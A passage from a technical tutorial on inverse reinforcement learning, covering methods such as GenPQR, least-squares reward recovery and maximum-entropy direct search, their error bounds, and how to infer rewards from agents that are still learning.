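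All these rates assume the same β for every pair. Xing considers people who find some differences easier to notice than others, so that β varies from pair to pair. Suppose the true rewards of tea, coffee and juice are 2, 1 and 0, and people choose tea over coffee 60 percent of the time, tea over juice 60 percent, and coffee over juice 88 percent. In each pair, the majority chooses the better drink. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks coffee above tea, because coffee's large margin over juice outweighs its narrow loss to tea. Collecting more comparisons makes the observer more confident in this wrong ranking.

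## Step four: estimate rewards in sequential problems

In a sequential problem, the observer has to count choices and take logarithms, as in step three, and then separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows.

One approach is to estimate the policy first and then solve for a reward that explains it. The other is to search over reward functions, comparing how the agent would behave under each candidate with the observed behavior. Economists have used both for decades. Among the classical methods Kang surveys, Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm (1987) searches over rewards and solves the agent's whole decision problem again for each candidate. Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided those repeated solutions by starting from estimated choice probabilities.

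Except where noted, the agent below is soft-optimal and the observer knows β and γ.

### Estimating the policy first

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls its version of the first route GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. The observer has a list of transitions (s, a, s′) and has chosen a normalisation from step one, with weights μ(a | s) and a required average reward g(s) in each state. The method has three steps.

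1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state. Its predicted probabilities are the estimated policy π̂. Set u(s,a) = (1/β) log π̂(a | s).
2. Solve the linear equation Q_μ(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γE[ Σ_b μ(b | s′) Q_μ(s′,b) ].
3. Set R(s,a) = Q_μ(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q_μ(s,b) + g(s).

Q_μ is the action value for an imaginary agent that follows μ and receives u − g as its reward, not the original agent's own action value. To see why the method works, let W(s) be the weighted average of Q_μ in state s. Step 2 then becomes Q_μ = u − g + γE[W(s′)], and substituting this into step 3 gives R = u − W(s) + γE[W(s′)]. This is the formula for the rewards that fit the behaviour, with c = −W, and the weighted average of R in each state is g(s).

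The equation has no maximum or log-sum-exp because the observer already has an estimate of the policy. In this respect, the inverse problem is easier than the agent's planning problem.

Suppose an observer sees the two-state agent from step one 100 times in each state. The agent stays 76 times in A and 53 times in B, while the true probabilities of staying are 0.8 and 0.5. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and require the rewards in each state to sum to zero, so that μ is one half for each action and g is zero. Solving the equation gives W(A) = −1.62 and W(B) = −1.47. The estimated rewards for staying are 0.54 in A and 0.10 in B, and the reward for moving is the negative of the reward for staying in each state. Under this normalisation, the true rewards for staying are 0.64 and 0.06.

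If there are too many states for a table, or the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, fitted Q-evaluation can do step 2. It starts with Q_μ = 0. For each recorded transition, it computes the right side of the equation using the observed next state, then fits a regression that predicts these numbers from s and a. The fitted function becomes the new Q_μ, and the procedure repeats.

Fitted Q-evaluation holds the right side fixed during each regression. This avoids a bias that arises when we instead choose the function that minimises the squared gap between the two sides over all recorded transitions. A single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right side, but squaring the gap adds the variance of the next state's value, so the minimisation favours functions that vary little across next states, whether or not they solve the equation. Kang explains this problem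 for the soft Bellman equation, and the same argument applies here.

### How GenPQR compares with DeepPQR

DeepPQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues published in 2020, takes the same approach but requires an anchor action with a known reward. It learns the anchor action's value only from transitions in which the agent took that action. It then reconstructs the other action values from ratios of choice probabilities and fits another network to the resulting rewards. GenPQR learns from every transition and doesn't need that final regression.

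The GenPQR paper compares the two methods in a simulated environment with five-dimensional states, five actions, deterministic transitions, ten-step trajectories and γ = 0.9. Both methods used the same estimated policy. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, averaged over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Share of transitions with the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
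| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when the anchor is scarce. With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from five to 40 reduced the number of anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The choice of components matters as much as the choice of method. In a separate test with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 when it used a plain neural-network classifier for the policy and a neural network for the regression. Taking the policy from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning instead raised the error to 0.63. With boosted decision trees for the regression, the error was 1.07 under either policy, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79. The reward learned by the adversarial method had a correlation of −0.01 with the true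 reward. That method assumed that the reward depends only on the state, but the true reward also depended on the action.

Another experiment used 20 actions and a second dataset that recorded states and outcomes but not actions. The average outcome in each state gives g(s), as with the hospital data in step one. With 100 trajectories of outcome data, the error was 0.45, no better than the 0.44 from the anchor normalisation. With 5,000 trajectories, the error fell to 0.21. DeepPQR, which cannot use such data, had an error of 2.25.

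### What determines GenPQR's error

The paper bounds the root-mean-square error of the reward, averaged over the states and actions that the agent actually visits. For β = 1 the bound is

reward error ≤ √C₁ × [ error in solving for Q_μ + ( 1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ) ) × error in log π̂ ]

and for any other known β, the right side is divided by β. C₁ is the largest value of μ(a | s)/π(a | s), so it is large when the normalisation puts weight on an action that the agent rarely takes. For the two-state agent it is 5 with moving as the anchor, 2.5 with equal weights and 2 with staying as the anchor. C₂ also reflects how well the agent's visits cover the states that an agent following μ would reach.

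With fitted Q-evaluation, the error in Q_μ has several sources. The regression has sampling error of order √(d/n) for n transitions and a function class of dimension d, and the class may not contain the right function. Errors in the estimated policy carry over into the regression targets. Stopping after K passes leaves an error proportional to γ^K. The experiments used eight passes with γ = 0.9, so this factor was about 0.43. Any part of the early-stopping error that is the same for all actions in a state cancels in step 3, but the rest may help explain why the 20-action experiment had an error of 0.10 even with the true policy and the true g.

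The bound can be tightened. Classifiers usually come with guarantees on KL(π ‖ π̂), and the paper converts these into an error in log π̂ by multiplying the square root of the divergence by √(2/p), where p is the smallest action probability. Let x = log(π̂/π). The divergence is then the average of e^x − 1 − x under π, and x is never below −log(1/p). On that range,

e^x − 1 − x ≥ x² / ( 2 + log(1/p) )

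because the ratio of the left side to x² increases with x, so checking the lowest value of x is enough. The factor √(2/p) can therefore be replaced by √(2 + log(1/p)). The experiments clipped estimated probabilities at about 0.01, and for p = 0.01 the factor falls from 14 to 2.6. Rare actions can still cause large errors through C₁ and C₂.

### The least-squares representative

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, by Belomestny and colleagues, also estimates the policy first but uses a different rule to pick a reward. Let ρ(s,a) be the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Among the rewards R_c that fit the behaviour, the method picks the one with the smallest average square,

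Σ ρ(s,a) R_c(s,a)²

The two-state agent spends 5/7 of its time in A. Its least-squares reward is 0.37 for staying in A, −0.90 for moving from A, −0.22 for staying in B and −0.34 for moving from B. These rewards average zero over the long run, but not within either state. Since ρ depends on the agent's habits and surroundings, two agents with the same true reward can have different least-squares rewards. The least-squares reward is a well-defined target for estimation, but nothing suggests that it is closer to what the agent values than any other reward in the set.

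The least-squares method has the advantage of being stable, because it only removes from (1/β) log π everything that a shaping term could explain. This is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, so the error in the reward, weighted by ρ, is at most the error in (1/β) log π̂. Unlike GenPQR's bound, this one does not contain 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

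The observer needs the exact transition probabilities and ρ to compute the projection. If these are unknown, the paper's method approximates the transitions with a finite set of basis functions and solves for the reward by stochastic approximation. The approximation error is again multiplied by γ/(1 − γ).

The statistical guarantee covers a single long trajectory of n steps. Suppose every candidate policy gives each action a probability of at least α, and let D measure the size of the class of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, up to constant factors,

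average KL(π ‖ π̂) ≤ Δ + Mτ/n

(average squared reward error) ≤ (1/β²) × ( 2 + log(1/α) ) × ( Δ + Mτ/n )

Δ is KL(true policy ‖ best candidate policy), in the same order as in forecasting, plus any penalty the method puts on that candidate. τ is the mixing time, and M is roughly (D log(n/α) + log(1/δ)) × (2 + log(1/α)).

The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the agent's state depends little on where it started. Consecutive steps of one trajectory are not independent, so n steps carry about as much information as n/τ independent ones. The two-state agent has τ = 2, so 10,000 steps of its behaviour count as about 5,000 independent observations. If it switched states only once in a hundred steps, τ would be about 70 and the same number of steps would count as about 140.

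This bound depends on the smallest probability α only through log(1/α), which grows in proportion to β for a Boltzmann agent. It therefore avoids the exponential growth in β of the sup-norm error in step three. The improvement comes from the error measure, which gives little weight to actions the agent rarely takes, so a reward with a small average error can still be very inaccurate for those actions.

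With continuous states, the rate depends on how smoothly the action values vary. Suppose the state has k coordinates and the soft action values have b derivatives, roughly speaking. The squared error is then of order

( |A|τ / (β²n) )^( 2b/(2b + k) )

up to logarithms and constants. With b = 2 and one coordinate, halving the root-mean-square error takes 5.7 times as much data. With five coordinates it takes 23 times as much.

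The paper also proves that no estimator can improve this rate's dependence on n, |A| or β. The lower bound is for rewards R_c with c fixed in advance, so it applies even if the observer knows the shaping term. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from estimating the policy. The proof assumes transitions that mix quickly, so it does not show that the dependence on τ is necessary.

### Searching over rewards directly

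The second route is useful when the reward is simpler than the policy. A driver might care about five things, such as travel time and tolls, while the best turn at each junction depends on the whole map. The observer can write the reward as R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), with d known features φ, and search over the unknown weights w.

The results below concern episodes of a fixed length without discounting, and n now counts episodes. Let π_R be the soft-optimal policy for R. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward that minimises

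−(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log π_R(a_t | s_t)

where the sums run over episodes i and steps t. The other objective is a game between the reward and an imaginary competitor to the agent:

minimise over R: max over π of { E_π[ total reward + total entropy/β ] } − (observed average total reward)

The best response π is π_R, so the first term is J*(R), the highest achievable sum of reward and entropy bonus. Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method minimises this min-max objective, as does generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular way to train policies from demonstrations.

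When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a basic algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights and computes the average feature totals that the soft-optimal policy would produce. It then raises the weight of each feature whose total is higher in the agent's record than under the policy, and lowers the weight of each feature whose total is lower. It repeats these steps until the totals match.

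### Why the two objectives can disagree

For a soft-optimal agent, (1/β) log π_R(a_t | s_t) equals R(s_t,a_t) + E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_t), where V is the soft value function for R. Adding this up over an episode, most of the values cancel, leaving

−(1/β) Σ_t log π_R(a_t | s_t) = V(s₁) − Σ_t R(s_t,a_t) + Σ_t ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] )

The left side is the likelihood objective for one episode, divided by β. If every episode starts in the same state, the first two terms on the right are the min-max objective. The last sum is the agent's luck, or how much better or worse the next states turned out than expected given its actions.

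Luck averages to zero, so with unlimited data the two objectives have the same minimiser. If transitions are deterministic, there is no luck, and the objectives agree on every dataset. With random transitions and a finite dataset, they generally have different minimisers.

Suppose a walker chooses each day between the path home and the path to a lake. The lake path floods half the time, and when it floods, it leads home too. Reaching the lake is worth w, everything else is worth 0, and β = 1. The lake path is worth w/2 on average, so the walker takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w/2)).

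Suppose the true w is 0. Over 100 days the walker sets out for the lake 50 times and, by chance, gets there 30 times instead of the expected 25. Maximum likelihood uses the 50 choices and correctly estimates w = 0. The min-max method finds the w at which the walker would reach the lake on 30 percent of days on average. The walker would have to set out on 60 percent of days, so the five extra arrivals raise the estimate to 2 log(0.6/0.4) = 0.81.

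Over many such records, the min-max estimate has three times the variance of the likelihood estimate, so it needs three times as many days to reach the same precision. If the lake path were open only one day in ten, the min-max estimate would need 19 times as many.

The min-max objective is easier to optimize than the likelihood objective. For each fixed policy, the quantity being maximized is linear in R, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so a local search cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The likelihood objective is also convex when transitions are deterministic, even if the starting state is random, but it may not be convex when transitions are random.

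*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this with a two-step example. In state x, action a leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and action b earns nothing. The agent chose b, moved to y and then chose a. The table compares the two objectives at two candidate rewards and at the point halfway between them, with β = 1.

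| θ_x, θ_y | Likelihood objective | Min-max objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| −1, 3 (halfway) | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| −4, 2 | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The likelihood objective is higher at the midpoint between the two candidates than at either candidate, so it is not convex. A search that starts on the wrong side of this rise may never reach the best reward.

### How fast the direct search converges

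In the same paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the min-max estimate converges quickly when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. If transitions are deterministic and some choice of weights reproduces the agent's behaviour, the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions over whole trajectories is of order d/n. For large n it averages about d/(2n), the same as for one-step choices with d features, and this leading term doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

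Earlier error bounds for this kind of method shrank only as 1/√n and grew with the square of the episode length. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes ten times as many episodes at the new rate and a hundred times as many at the old one.

The error in the weights, ŵ − w, has a matching bound. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of J* with respect to the weights. In the notation used here, where β is the inverse of the paper's β,

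(ŵ − w)ᵀ H (ŵ − w) is of order d/(βn)

H gives little weight to combinations of features that hardly affect the agent's behaviour, so errors in those combinations can remain large. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order. Any set of weights has others nearby for which a given method has an error of at least a constant times d/(βn) with probability at least one half. The min-max method therefore has the best possible rate in this setting, up to logarithmic factors.

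The d/n result applies once n passes a threshold, which is high if some combination of features barely affects behaviour. Below the threshold, a weaker bound holds, with an extra factor that depends on β and the size of the features. If no weights reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, the estimate still approaches the best approximation the features allow.

With random transitions, d has to be replaced by a larger number that includes the variation due to luck. In the lake example that number is 3, although there is only one feature. For maximum likelihood, however, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between trajectory distributions, is still of order d/n up to logarithms, provided the global optimum can be found. They leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random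 transitions, even with small tables of states and actions.

A classical technique gives at least a partial answer by taking one Newton step on the likelihood from the min-max estimate, which convex optimisation can find. Under standard smoothness conditions, one step from an estimate whose error is of order 1/√n gives the same large-sample precision as the likelihood optimum. In the lake example, the step moves the estimate from 0.81 to −0.02, close to the likelihood optimum of 0. For a fixed finite problem with known transitions and the right features, this removes the need for a global search once n is large. This result does not bound how large n must be, and a proof for finite samples would need such a bound across problems.

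### Learning the whole set of possible rewards

Some researchers avoid choosing a reward at all and estimate the entire set of rewards that fit, known as the feasible set. For a soft-optimal agent, the formula for R_c shows what this requires. Let C be the difference between the largest and smallest values of c. Using an estimated policy and estimated transition probabilities changes R_c(s,a) by at most

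(1/β) | log π̂(a | s) − log π(a | s) | + γC × (total variation error in the transition probabilities)

where the total variation error is the largest error in the probability of any event. To learn the set accurately everywhere, the observer therefore needs good estimates of where every action leads, including actions that the agent almost never takes. Demonstrations alone provide little such data.

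This is one reason much of the literature gives the observer a generative model, a simulator they can query at any state and action. Alberto Metelli and colleagues began this line of work in 2021 and later added lower bounds on the number of queries. Belomestny and colleagues describe further work that replaces the simulator with a fixed dataset and assumptions about what the data cover. In that setting, Zhao and colleagues ask whether inverse reinforcement learning is statistically harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, and Lazzati and colleagues develop cautious methods.

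All of these papers assume a perfectly optimal agent. Their feasible sets come from inequalities, since the chosen action only has to be at least as good as the others. A Boltzmann agent's choice frequencies give equations for the reward, so the numbers of samples needed in the two literatures are not directly comparable.

Lazzati and Metelli analyse both kinds of agent in one setting, but they estimate the average of the feasible set instead of the set itself. Suppose there are 100 states and five actions, each trajectory visits any state with probability at least 0.1, and the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of failure. If the agent is optimal and deterministic, about 76 trajectories are enough to recover the average reward exactly, because one visit to a state reveals the agent's action there.

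For a soft-optimal agent, the average reward is proportional to log π, so the observer must estimate every action probability. If none is below 0.05, guaranteeing a sup-norm error of at most 0.1 in log π requires about 36 million trajectories. That figure is pessimistic, since a normal approximation with a correction for 500 simultaneous estimates suggests that about 290,000 are enough. The soft-optimal agent still requires more trajectories than the other agent because the observer is trying to learn more about it.

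### Choosing a route

An observer who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can stop after fitting the classifier, because log π ranks them correctly. The choice of method matters when the observer wants to interpret the reward or use it under new conditions.

If the observer has a log of transitions but no model of the environment, GenPQR is the natural choice because it needs only a classifier and a regression. Direct search has to solve the agent's planning problem for every candidate reward, which requires known transitions or a good simulator.

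Knowledge of the features can outweigh this. With five trusted features and a simulator, direct search has only five numbers to estimate, while the classifier may need a large network to represent the same behaviour. But the policy may also be a simple function of the state even when no reward built from the available features would produce it. One can check by training both and comparing their predictions on held-out choices. If the classifier predicts much better, either the features leave out something the reward depends on or the agent isn't soft-optimal.

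GenPQR's normalisation should put its weight on actions that the agent takes often, so a rarely taken action is a poor choice of anchor. However, the fact that an agent takes an action often is no evidence that the action's reward is zero. Direct search requires every combination of features to have some effect on the agent's choices, but it does not require the agent to visit every state. An eigenvalue of H near zero indicates a combination whose effect on reward the data cannot determine precisely.

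When the transitions are random and the observer can simulate them, the min-max method followed by a likelihood step is a reasonable default. When the transitions are deterministic, the likelihood step is unnecessary because both objectives give the same answer.

For an agent that applies softmax to ordinary action values, GenPQR changes only in step 1, where u becomes (1/β) log( π̂(a | s) / max_b π̂(b | s) ), because the shaping terms are the same. Among the direct methods, maximum likelihood still applies, with ordinary action values in place of soft ones, but the min-max objective doesn't, because this agent's policy doesn't maximise reward plus entropy.

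## Step five: allow for an agent that is still learning

So far the woman at the drinks counter has known what she likes. Suppose instead that she has never tried the counter's tea, coffee or juice. Her first orders are guesses, and they change as she learns how much she enjoys each drink. An observer who sees only her orders has to infer her tastes while she is still discovering them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat this as a repeated prediction problem. In each round t, the observer estimates a reward function R_t from the learner's earlier actions alone. The learner then acts and receives her true reward, which the observer never sees. An action's reward is the same each time she takes it, and the paper leaves open whether its results extend to rewards that vary by chance. The observer wants the cumulative error to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

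### Two models of the learner

A no-regret learner's average shortfall against the best fixed action goes to zero. Formally,

Σ_t ( max_a R*(a) − R*(a_t) ) ≤ f(T)

for some f with f(T)/T going to zero. This limits how much reward the learner gives up but says nothing about how she chooses.

A Boltzmann learner has a reward estimate of her own, R̂_t, and follows its Boltzmann policy with a fixed β. Her estimate approaches the truth in the sense that

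Σ_t max_a |R̂_t(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T)

where f, the learning bound, grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1.

A Boltzmann learner usually has linear regret because she keeps making mistakes even after her estimate is right. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 2, she still loses an average of 0.21 each morning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that β here describes an inability to optimise, not a plan for exploring. β could represent exploration only if it grew over time.

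An observer of a no-regret learner can keep best-response regret low, but no method can guarantee sublinear KL or sup-norm error. For a Boltzmann learner, a simple counting method has a bound on sup-norm error, while the KL and best-response results are conjectures, discussed in step six. The paper reports the same pattern in the stateless and sequential settings, though its sequential result for copying a no-regret learner does not hold as stated.

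### What a no-regret learner can hide

The impossibility results rest on one example, in which the woman orders tea every morning from the first day. She has zero regret if her rewards for tea, coffee and juice are 1, 0 and 0. She also has zero regret if all three rewards are ⅓, because no order is then a mistake. The observer sees the same record in both cases and so makes the same estimates.

The two reward functions differ by ⅔ for tea. By the triangle inequality, any estimate's sup-norm errors under the two functions add up to at least ⅔, so the cumulative error is at least T/3 under one of them. Normalising the rewards to sum to 1 doesn't help, because both functions already sum to 1.

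For the KL error, Abdel Sadek and colleagues combine this result with a lower bound on KL divergence in terms of the distance between two policies. The step needs an extra check, because reward functions that are far apart can have the same Boltzmann policy, for instance when they differ by a constant. These two don't. At β = 1, one gives each drink a probability of ⅓, and the other gives tea 0.576 and the other drinks 0.212 each. Call these policies p₁ and p₂. For any estimated policy p,

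KL(p ‖ p₁) + KL(p ‖ p₂) ≥ −2 log Σ_a √( p₁(a) p₂(a) ) = 0.061

The cumulative KL error is therefore at least 0.03T under one of the two rewards. The argument works for any β above zero, but at β = 0 both policies are uniform, so the KL error is zero.

Economists have met the same limit. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) assumes only that bidders in an auction have small regret, so it infers a set of possible private values for each bidder instead of a single value. In general games this set can have almost any shape. For the sponsored search auctions in the study, it is convex and can be estimated well. This is because bidders face conditions that change from round to round, unlike the woman's fixed menu, and each change tests their choices again.

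### Copying the learner

Best-response regret only requires the observer to find a good action, and a no-regret learner takes good actions most of the time. The observer can give a reward of 1 to whatever she ordered yesterday and 0 to everything else. The best response to this estimate is to order the same drink again, so the observer's loss each morning is the learner's loss from the morning before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess costs at most 1, and hence

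cumulative best-response regret ≤ 1 + f(T)

Copying works poorly with a Boltzmann learner, since it repeats her mistakes and loses 0.21 a morning in the example above.

An observer who needs only one recommendation at the end can name the drink they copied most often. By the conversion in step two, the regret of this recommendation is at most |A|(1 + f(T))/T. With three drinks, f(T) = √T and 10,000 mornings, this bound is about 0.03.

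The impossibility results also apply to a single final estimate. Suppose a method's final estimate after t rounds has error at most f(t)/t, where f never decreases. Rerunning the method every round, as in step two, gives a cumulative error of at most f(T)(1 + log T) after T rounds. If the error bound shrank like a power of t, the cumulative error would be sublinear, which the tea drinker example rules out. These conversions hold for any model of the learner.

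### Copying in a sequential problem

Abdel Sadek and colleagues claim that the same idea works when actions affect later states. In each state, the observer copies the action the learner last took there, and they claim the best-response regret is at most |S| + f(T). They say the stateless proof also works here, but it doesn't under their definition of sequential regret, because the observer's policies then follow a different path through the states from the learner's.

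The stated bound fails for long episodes, as an example with two doors shows. An episode of T steps begins in front of the doors, each of which leads to a room with no way out. One room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. The learner happens to take the right door at once, so her regret is zero, and with three states the stated bound is 3. The observer must name a first policy before seeing her do anything. If the good room could be behind either door, that policy takes the wrong one in one of the two cases and loses T − 1. Choosing a door at random still loses (T − 1)/2 on average, so no other method can satisfy the bound when T is large.

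A weaker version holds if we judge the observer's choices in the states the learner visits. Define the cost of an action as the highest action value in the state minus the value of that action. The learner's regret equals the expected sum of the costs of her actions. Whenever she returns to a state, the copied action costs what she paid there on her previous visit, so copying adds only the cost of a first guess in each state. If no action costs more than G, the total is at most

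|S|G + f(T)

which matches the stated bound when G = 1. The argument also assumes that costs stay the same as the episode nears its end. In the two-door example, the wrong door costs T − 1.

### Counting the choices of a Boltzmann learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply their averaging strategy, the counting estimator from step three, to a Boltzmann learner. The learner's early orders reflect mistaken beliefs, but their share of the record shrinks as more orders are added.

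The proof splits the error in the frequencies into two parts. Let p_t be the frequencies before round t, let p̄_t be the average of the policies the learner actually followed, and let p* be the Boltzmann policy of the true reward. Then

p_t − p* = ( p_t − p̄_t ) + ( p̄_t − p* )

The first part is sampling noise ("predictor–learner error" in the paper). The orders aren't independent, because tomorrow's probabilities may depend on today's order. But given the past, each order still matches its probabilities on average, which is enough to apply the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The second part comes from the learner's mistakes. An error of ε in her reward estimate changes each choice probability by at most βε/2, so the average policy is off by at most (β/2) f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

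The conversion from probabilities to rewards in step two then multiplies both parts by 2/(βκ_t), where κ_t is the smallest probability under p_t or p*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sup-norm error in every round t after the learner has tried everything is therefore at most

(1/κ_t) × [ (2/β) √( 2L/(t − 1) ) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1) ]

where L = log(2|A|(T − 1)/δ). Summing over rounds gives the paper's Proposition 5. If f(T) = √T and κ_t stays away from zero, the sum grows as √T, up to a logarithm.

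The sum starts only once the learner has tried every action, since the estimator needs a positive count for each. At β = 10, it can take tens of thousands of mornings for the first juice order alone to appear, and the bound excludes all errors before then. The bound is also very loose just afterwards, because 1/κ_t is at least t − 1 when juice has appeared once in t − 1 orders.

Even later, 1/κ_t can be very large. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1, it is at least 1 + e^β. In the drinks example with β = 2, f(T) = √T and δ = 0.05, 1/κ_t is about 11, and the bound after 10,000 mornings is 0.59 for sampling noise plus 0.11 for the learner's mistakes. An observer who ignored the data and called all three drinks equal would have an error of 0.5. The bound falls to 0.5 after about 20,000 mornings when β = 2 and after about 12 billion when β = 10.

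Part of this is the loose noise term noted in step three, but the learner's early mistakes can also distort the observer's estimate for a long time. Suppose that at β = 10 the woman overrates juice at first and orders it on ten early mornings, and her later estimates are accurate. After 10,000 mornings the record has about 10 juices and 9,900 teas, so the observer estimates that juice is 0.69 below tea, when the true gap is 1. With her ordinary noise, she would take about 220,000 mornings to order another ten juices. An observer who suspects such a start should discard the early record.

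### Counting in each state

In the sequential setting, the observer counts choices separately in each state and estimates action values. Proposition 6 assumes that the learner's own errors in each state total at most f(N(s)) over her N(s) visits. If f grows as a square root, the weighted error is of order |S|√T, again up to a logarithm and the factor 1/κ, which now varies by state. A state enters the sum only after the learner has tried every action there.

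The factor |S| comes from the weights in step two. A state with N visits has an error of order 1/√N and a weight of √(N/(t − 1)), so its contribution is of order 1/√(t − 1) no matter how often the learner visits it. If we weight each state by its share of visits instead, the same proof gives √(|S|T).

The observer must know the sum of the true action values in each state, and the estimated values must have the same sum. Otherwise, the observer can learn the action values only up to an additive constant in each state, and the rewards computed from them still have the shaping ambiguity from step one.

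### Using a known exploration rule

An observer can't learn the tea drinker's preferences from her choices because she never tries anything else. Many learning procedures, however, have the agent try every action and drop the bad ones according to a rule. An observer who knows the rule can work out how bad an action must have looked when the agent dropped it.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies how to infer rewards from an agent that is still learning, as the inverse bandit problem. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy reward for it. In successive elimination, the learner tries all remaining actions in turn. After n tries of each, she drops any action whose average reward trails the best average by 2√(2 log T / n) or more.

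Suppose the woman's enjoyment varies from cup to cup around averages of 1 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for juice, and T is 10,000. She gives up juice after about 74 tries, when the threshold falls to 1, and coffee after about 295, when it falls to 0.5. An observer who sees her give up juice after 74 tries computes 2√(2 log T / 74) = 1.0, which is the gap between the averages for juice and tea.

Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to upper-confidence-bound algorithms. A learner using one picks the action with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that shrinks as she tries that action more. When she switches from one action to another, their sums must be nearly equal, so an observer can estimate the difference in average rewards from the difference in bonuses.

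This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which covers every no-regret learner, including one who starts with tea and never explores. A learner known to use successive elimination would produce different records under the tea drinker's two possible rewards. She would usually keep all three drinks in rotation if they were equally good, but would drop the other two after about 74 tries if tea were better by 1.

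The precision of the reward estimates depends on how much the learner explores. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any learning algorithm, the worst-case error in estimating an action's average reward is at least of order 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries that action. Their estimators achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Even an observer who saw n noisy samples of the reward could not improve on the 1/√n rate.

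But a learner with little regret soon stops trying bad actions. In the example, n grows only with log T, so observing 100 million mornings instead of 10,000 reduces the error by only about 30 percent. A more exploratory version of the algorithm, with regret of order T^(1/4), would try juice 288 times in 10,000 mornings instead of 74. The observer's error would be roughly halved, but the woman would have more bad drinks. In simulations with two actions, the mean squared error fell in inverse proportion to the learner's regret.

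Knowing only that a learner explores is not enough to recover the reward gaps between actions. An explore-then-commit learner tries actions at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then settles on the best one. Her regret is sublinear, but she fixes the length of her exploration phase in advance, so an observer can tell from her choices which action won but not by how much. If the observer knows the form of an elimination or confidence-bound rule but not the constant in its threshold, they can still recover all the gaps up to a common factor. For example, they could tell that juice is twice as far below tea as coffee is, much as they could with a Boltzmann agent whose β is unknown.

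A learner can reveal her rewards even by performing badly. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) consider win-stay-lose-shift, where each reward is 0 or 1 and the learner repeats an action after a 1 and switches after a 0. If she orders one of two drinks each morning, and they satisfy her 90 and 50 percent of the time, she orders the worse one on a sixth of mornings, so her regret grows linearly. But an observer can infer from each order whether she enjoyed the previous drink. After 600 mornings, the observer knows about 500 outcomes for the better drink and 100 for the worse, just as if they had seen the rewards directly.

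### Inferring beliefs from randomised learners

Elimination and confidence-bound rules choose deterministically once the learner has seen her rewards. People and many algorithms randomise. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, consider learners who pick action a with probability

v( (m_a − c) / σ_a )

where m_a is the learner's current estimate of the action's average reward, σ_a is her uncertainty about it, v is a known increasing function and c makes the probabilities add up to one. With an exponential for v and 1/β for every σ_a, this is the Boltzmann learner. Other choices of v approximate Thompson sampling, a common algorithm in which the learner picks each action with the probability that it is the best one.

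An observer who knows the choice probabilities can invert v to get (m_a − c)/σ_a. The uncertainties σ_a depend only on the prior, the size of the reward noise and how often the learner has tried each action, so the observer can compute them without seeing any rewards. The observer can then multiply by σ_a and subtract one action's result from another's. This cancels c and leaves the learner's current estimate of the gap between the two actions, which may differ from the true gap. The averaging strategy instead pools all rounds and relies on the beliefs averaging out to the truth.

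A single choice isn't enough to estimate the probabilities behind it. Petriconi and colleagues therefore study learners who update only between batches of choices, with 500 to 2,000 choices per batch in their simulations. The method becomes unstable as the learner settles on one action, because very different beliefs then produce almost the same behaviour. They count only rounds in which both the chosen action and the learner's favourite have a reasonable probability. Their main error measure divides by the number of all rounds, counted or not, so it falls towards zero as fewer rounds count. The average error within the counted rounds levels off.

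### Learners in sequential problems

In a sequential problem, the observer can look at how the policy changes from one update to the next. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner evaluates her current policy π₁ exactly, including the entropy bonus, and then moves to the Boltzmann policy π₂ for those action values. We can write the values as (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + g(s), where g is unknown. They also satisfy the soft Bellman equation for π₁. Substituting one into the other gives

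R(s,a) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + (γ/β) E[ KL( π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′) ) ] + g(s) − γE[g(s′)]

Two successive policies therefore determine the reward up to potential shaping. If the learner has converged, π₁ equals π₂, so the KL term is zero and the formula reduces to the one in step one. An observer who knows both policies and the transitions can identify the reward at least as well from a learner as from a converged agent.

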